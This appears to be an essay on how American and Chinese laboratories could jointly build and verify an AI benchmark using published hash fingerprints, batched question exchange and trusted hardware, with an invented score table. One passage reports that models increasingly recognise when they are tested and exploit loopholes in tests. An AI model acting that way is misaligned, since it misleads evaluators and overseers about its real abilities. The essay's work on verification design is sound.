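Research institutes can work on shared terms without waiting for their governments. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution in Washington put forward 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). CISS records that the two institutes held 14 rounds of unofficial talks between 2019 and June 2026, and that each had published three reports on terminology by then. Two sides that shared definitions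 would still need a common test, because they could agree that "dangerous autonomy" means a model's ability to copy itself to new computers without help and still disagree about whether a particular model had it.

### How a joint dataset could work

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory agree on a harmless subject, such as fixing faults in software, along with a format and a scoring rule. Each writes 2,000 questions in secret. They then take these steps:

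1. Each laboratory splits its questions and answers into 20 batches, adds a long random number to each batch, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of every batch.
2. Both download the same open-weight models and confirm that their copies are identical by comparing fingerprints of the weights.
3. They exchange the questions one batch at a time and check each batch against its fingerprint.
4. Each laboratory runs all 4,000 questions on every model and publishes a fingerprint of its full results.
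5. Both publish the questions, the models' answers, the software and the scores.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or knows how to make a second file with the same string. A laboratory that publishes the fingerprint of its questions first therefore cannot swap them later. A random number added to the file stops the other side from guessing a likely question, calculating its fingerprint and looking for a match.

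The US National Security Agency designed SHA-256, the usual method for fingerprinting files, so a Chinese official might object to it. China has its own standard, SM3. Each laboratory could publish both fingerprints for every batch, and anyone trying to substitute a different file would then need one that matched both.

Exchanging the questions in batches protects each laboratory against a partner that takes all its questions and leaves. A laboratory that withdrew after the tenth batch would have received at most 100 more questions than it gave, and everyone could see from the fingerprints that ten batches were missing. Fingerprinting the results in step 4 stops either laboratory from adjusting its scores after seeing the other's.

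The table gives invented results for one American and one Chinese model, both open-weight.

| | American-written questions | Chinese-written questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model's score | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Chinese model's score | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| American lead in points | 12 | −4 | 4 |

If each laboratory had published only the results from its own half of the questions, Washington would have announced a 12-point American lead and Beijing a 4-point Chinese lead. The 16-point difference shows how much the result depends on who wrote the questions. If neither side wrote questions that favoured its rival, the true gap lies between those two figures. It is exactly at the midpoint, a 4-point American lead, only if the two sets of questions were equally slanted. The slants need not be dishonest, since each laboratory would naturally write about the software its own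 engineers use.

A result would be much more persuasive if it held when the other country wrote the questions. If the American model also led by 8 points on questions China wrote, Beijing could not attribute the lead to the Americans' choice of questions.

Each side has to contribute enough questions to distinguish a real lead from chance. With 2,000 questions from each side, chance could move the overall gap by about 2 points in either direction, so a 4-point lead would be real but small. With 200 from each side, chance could move the gap by nearly 7 points.

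### The doubts that remain

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties when countries test each other's models: confirming that the testers have the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and ensuring that the test measures what it is meant to measure. Open weights largely deal with the first two, because both laboratories hold the same files and neither gives up a secret model, but they don't help with the third.

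| Doubt | What the joint design does about it |
|---|---|
| The other side changed its questions after seeing the scores | Removes it, through the published fingerprints |
| The other side ran the model badly or misreported the result | Removes most of it, because both laboratories run everything |
| The other side hid a batch that went badly | Makes the gap visible |
| The questions favour their author's country | Measures the difference but cannot show which side caused it |
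| A developer saw its own country's questions early | Reduces it if the developer released the model before anyone wrote the questions |
| The models behave differently in tests from real use | Does not address it |
| The best models are closed | Does not address it |

If the laboratories write their questions after the models come out, no developer can have trained a model on them, but the writers can try their drafts on a rival's model and keep the ones it fails. If they publish the fingerprints before the models come out, they cannot tailor questions in this way, but a laboratory could pass its questions to a friendly developer at home. The best compromise may be to test models released before the fingerprints as well as models released after them. If Chinese models did unusually well on Chinese questions only when released after the fingerprints, American readers would have reason to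 suspect a leak.

Even questions written in good faith can give misleading results. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them and to exploit loopholes in the test. Two laboratories that ran the same flawed test would get the same wrong answer. Publishing questions about weapons or hacking in step 5 would also spread dangerous knowledge, and each side might learn from the other's questions what the other's experts know. The laboratories could keep those questions unpublished, but then only the two governments could check the result.

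A private American laboratory might seem less threatening to Beijing than CAISI, but Chinese officials would not necessarily see its work as independent of Washington. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated victories at the board game Go by DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought, as a sign of American state power.

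The most serious limitation is that the strongest American models are closed, so the design would show whether the two countries' measurements agree but not which country is ahead. Scher and Thiergart discuss extending the tests to closed models by using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip. The American company would put in its encrypted weights, the Chinese laboratory would put in its encrypted questions, and the chip would run only software that both had approved, so neither would see the other's secrets. The chip could also confirm that the weights were the same ones the company sold to customers.

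Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a capable government. Both governments would also have to trust the hardware. Nvidia makes the most widely used chips with this feature, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Running the test on both companies' chips would let the two governments compare scores, but the weights would then be only as safe as the weaker chip.
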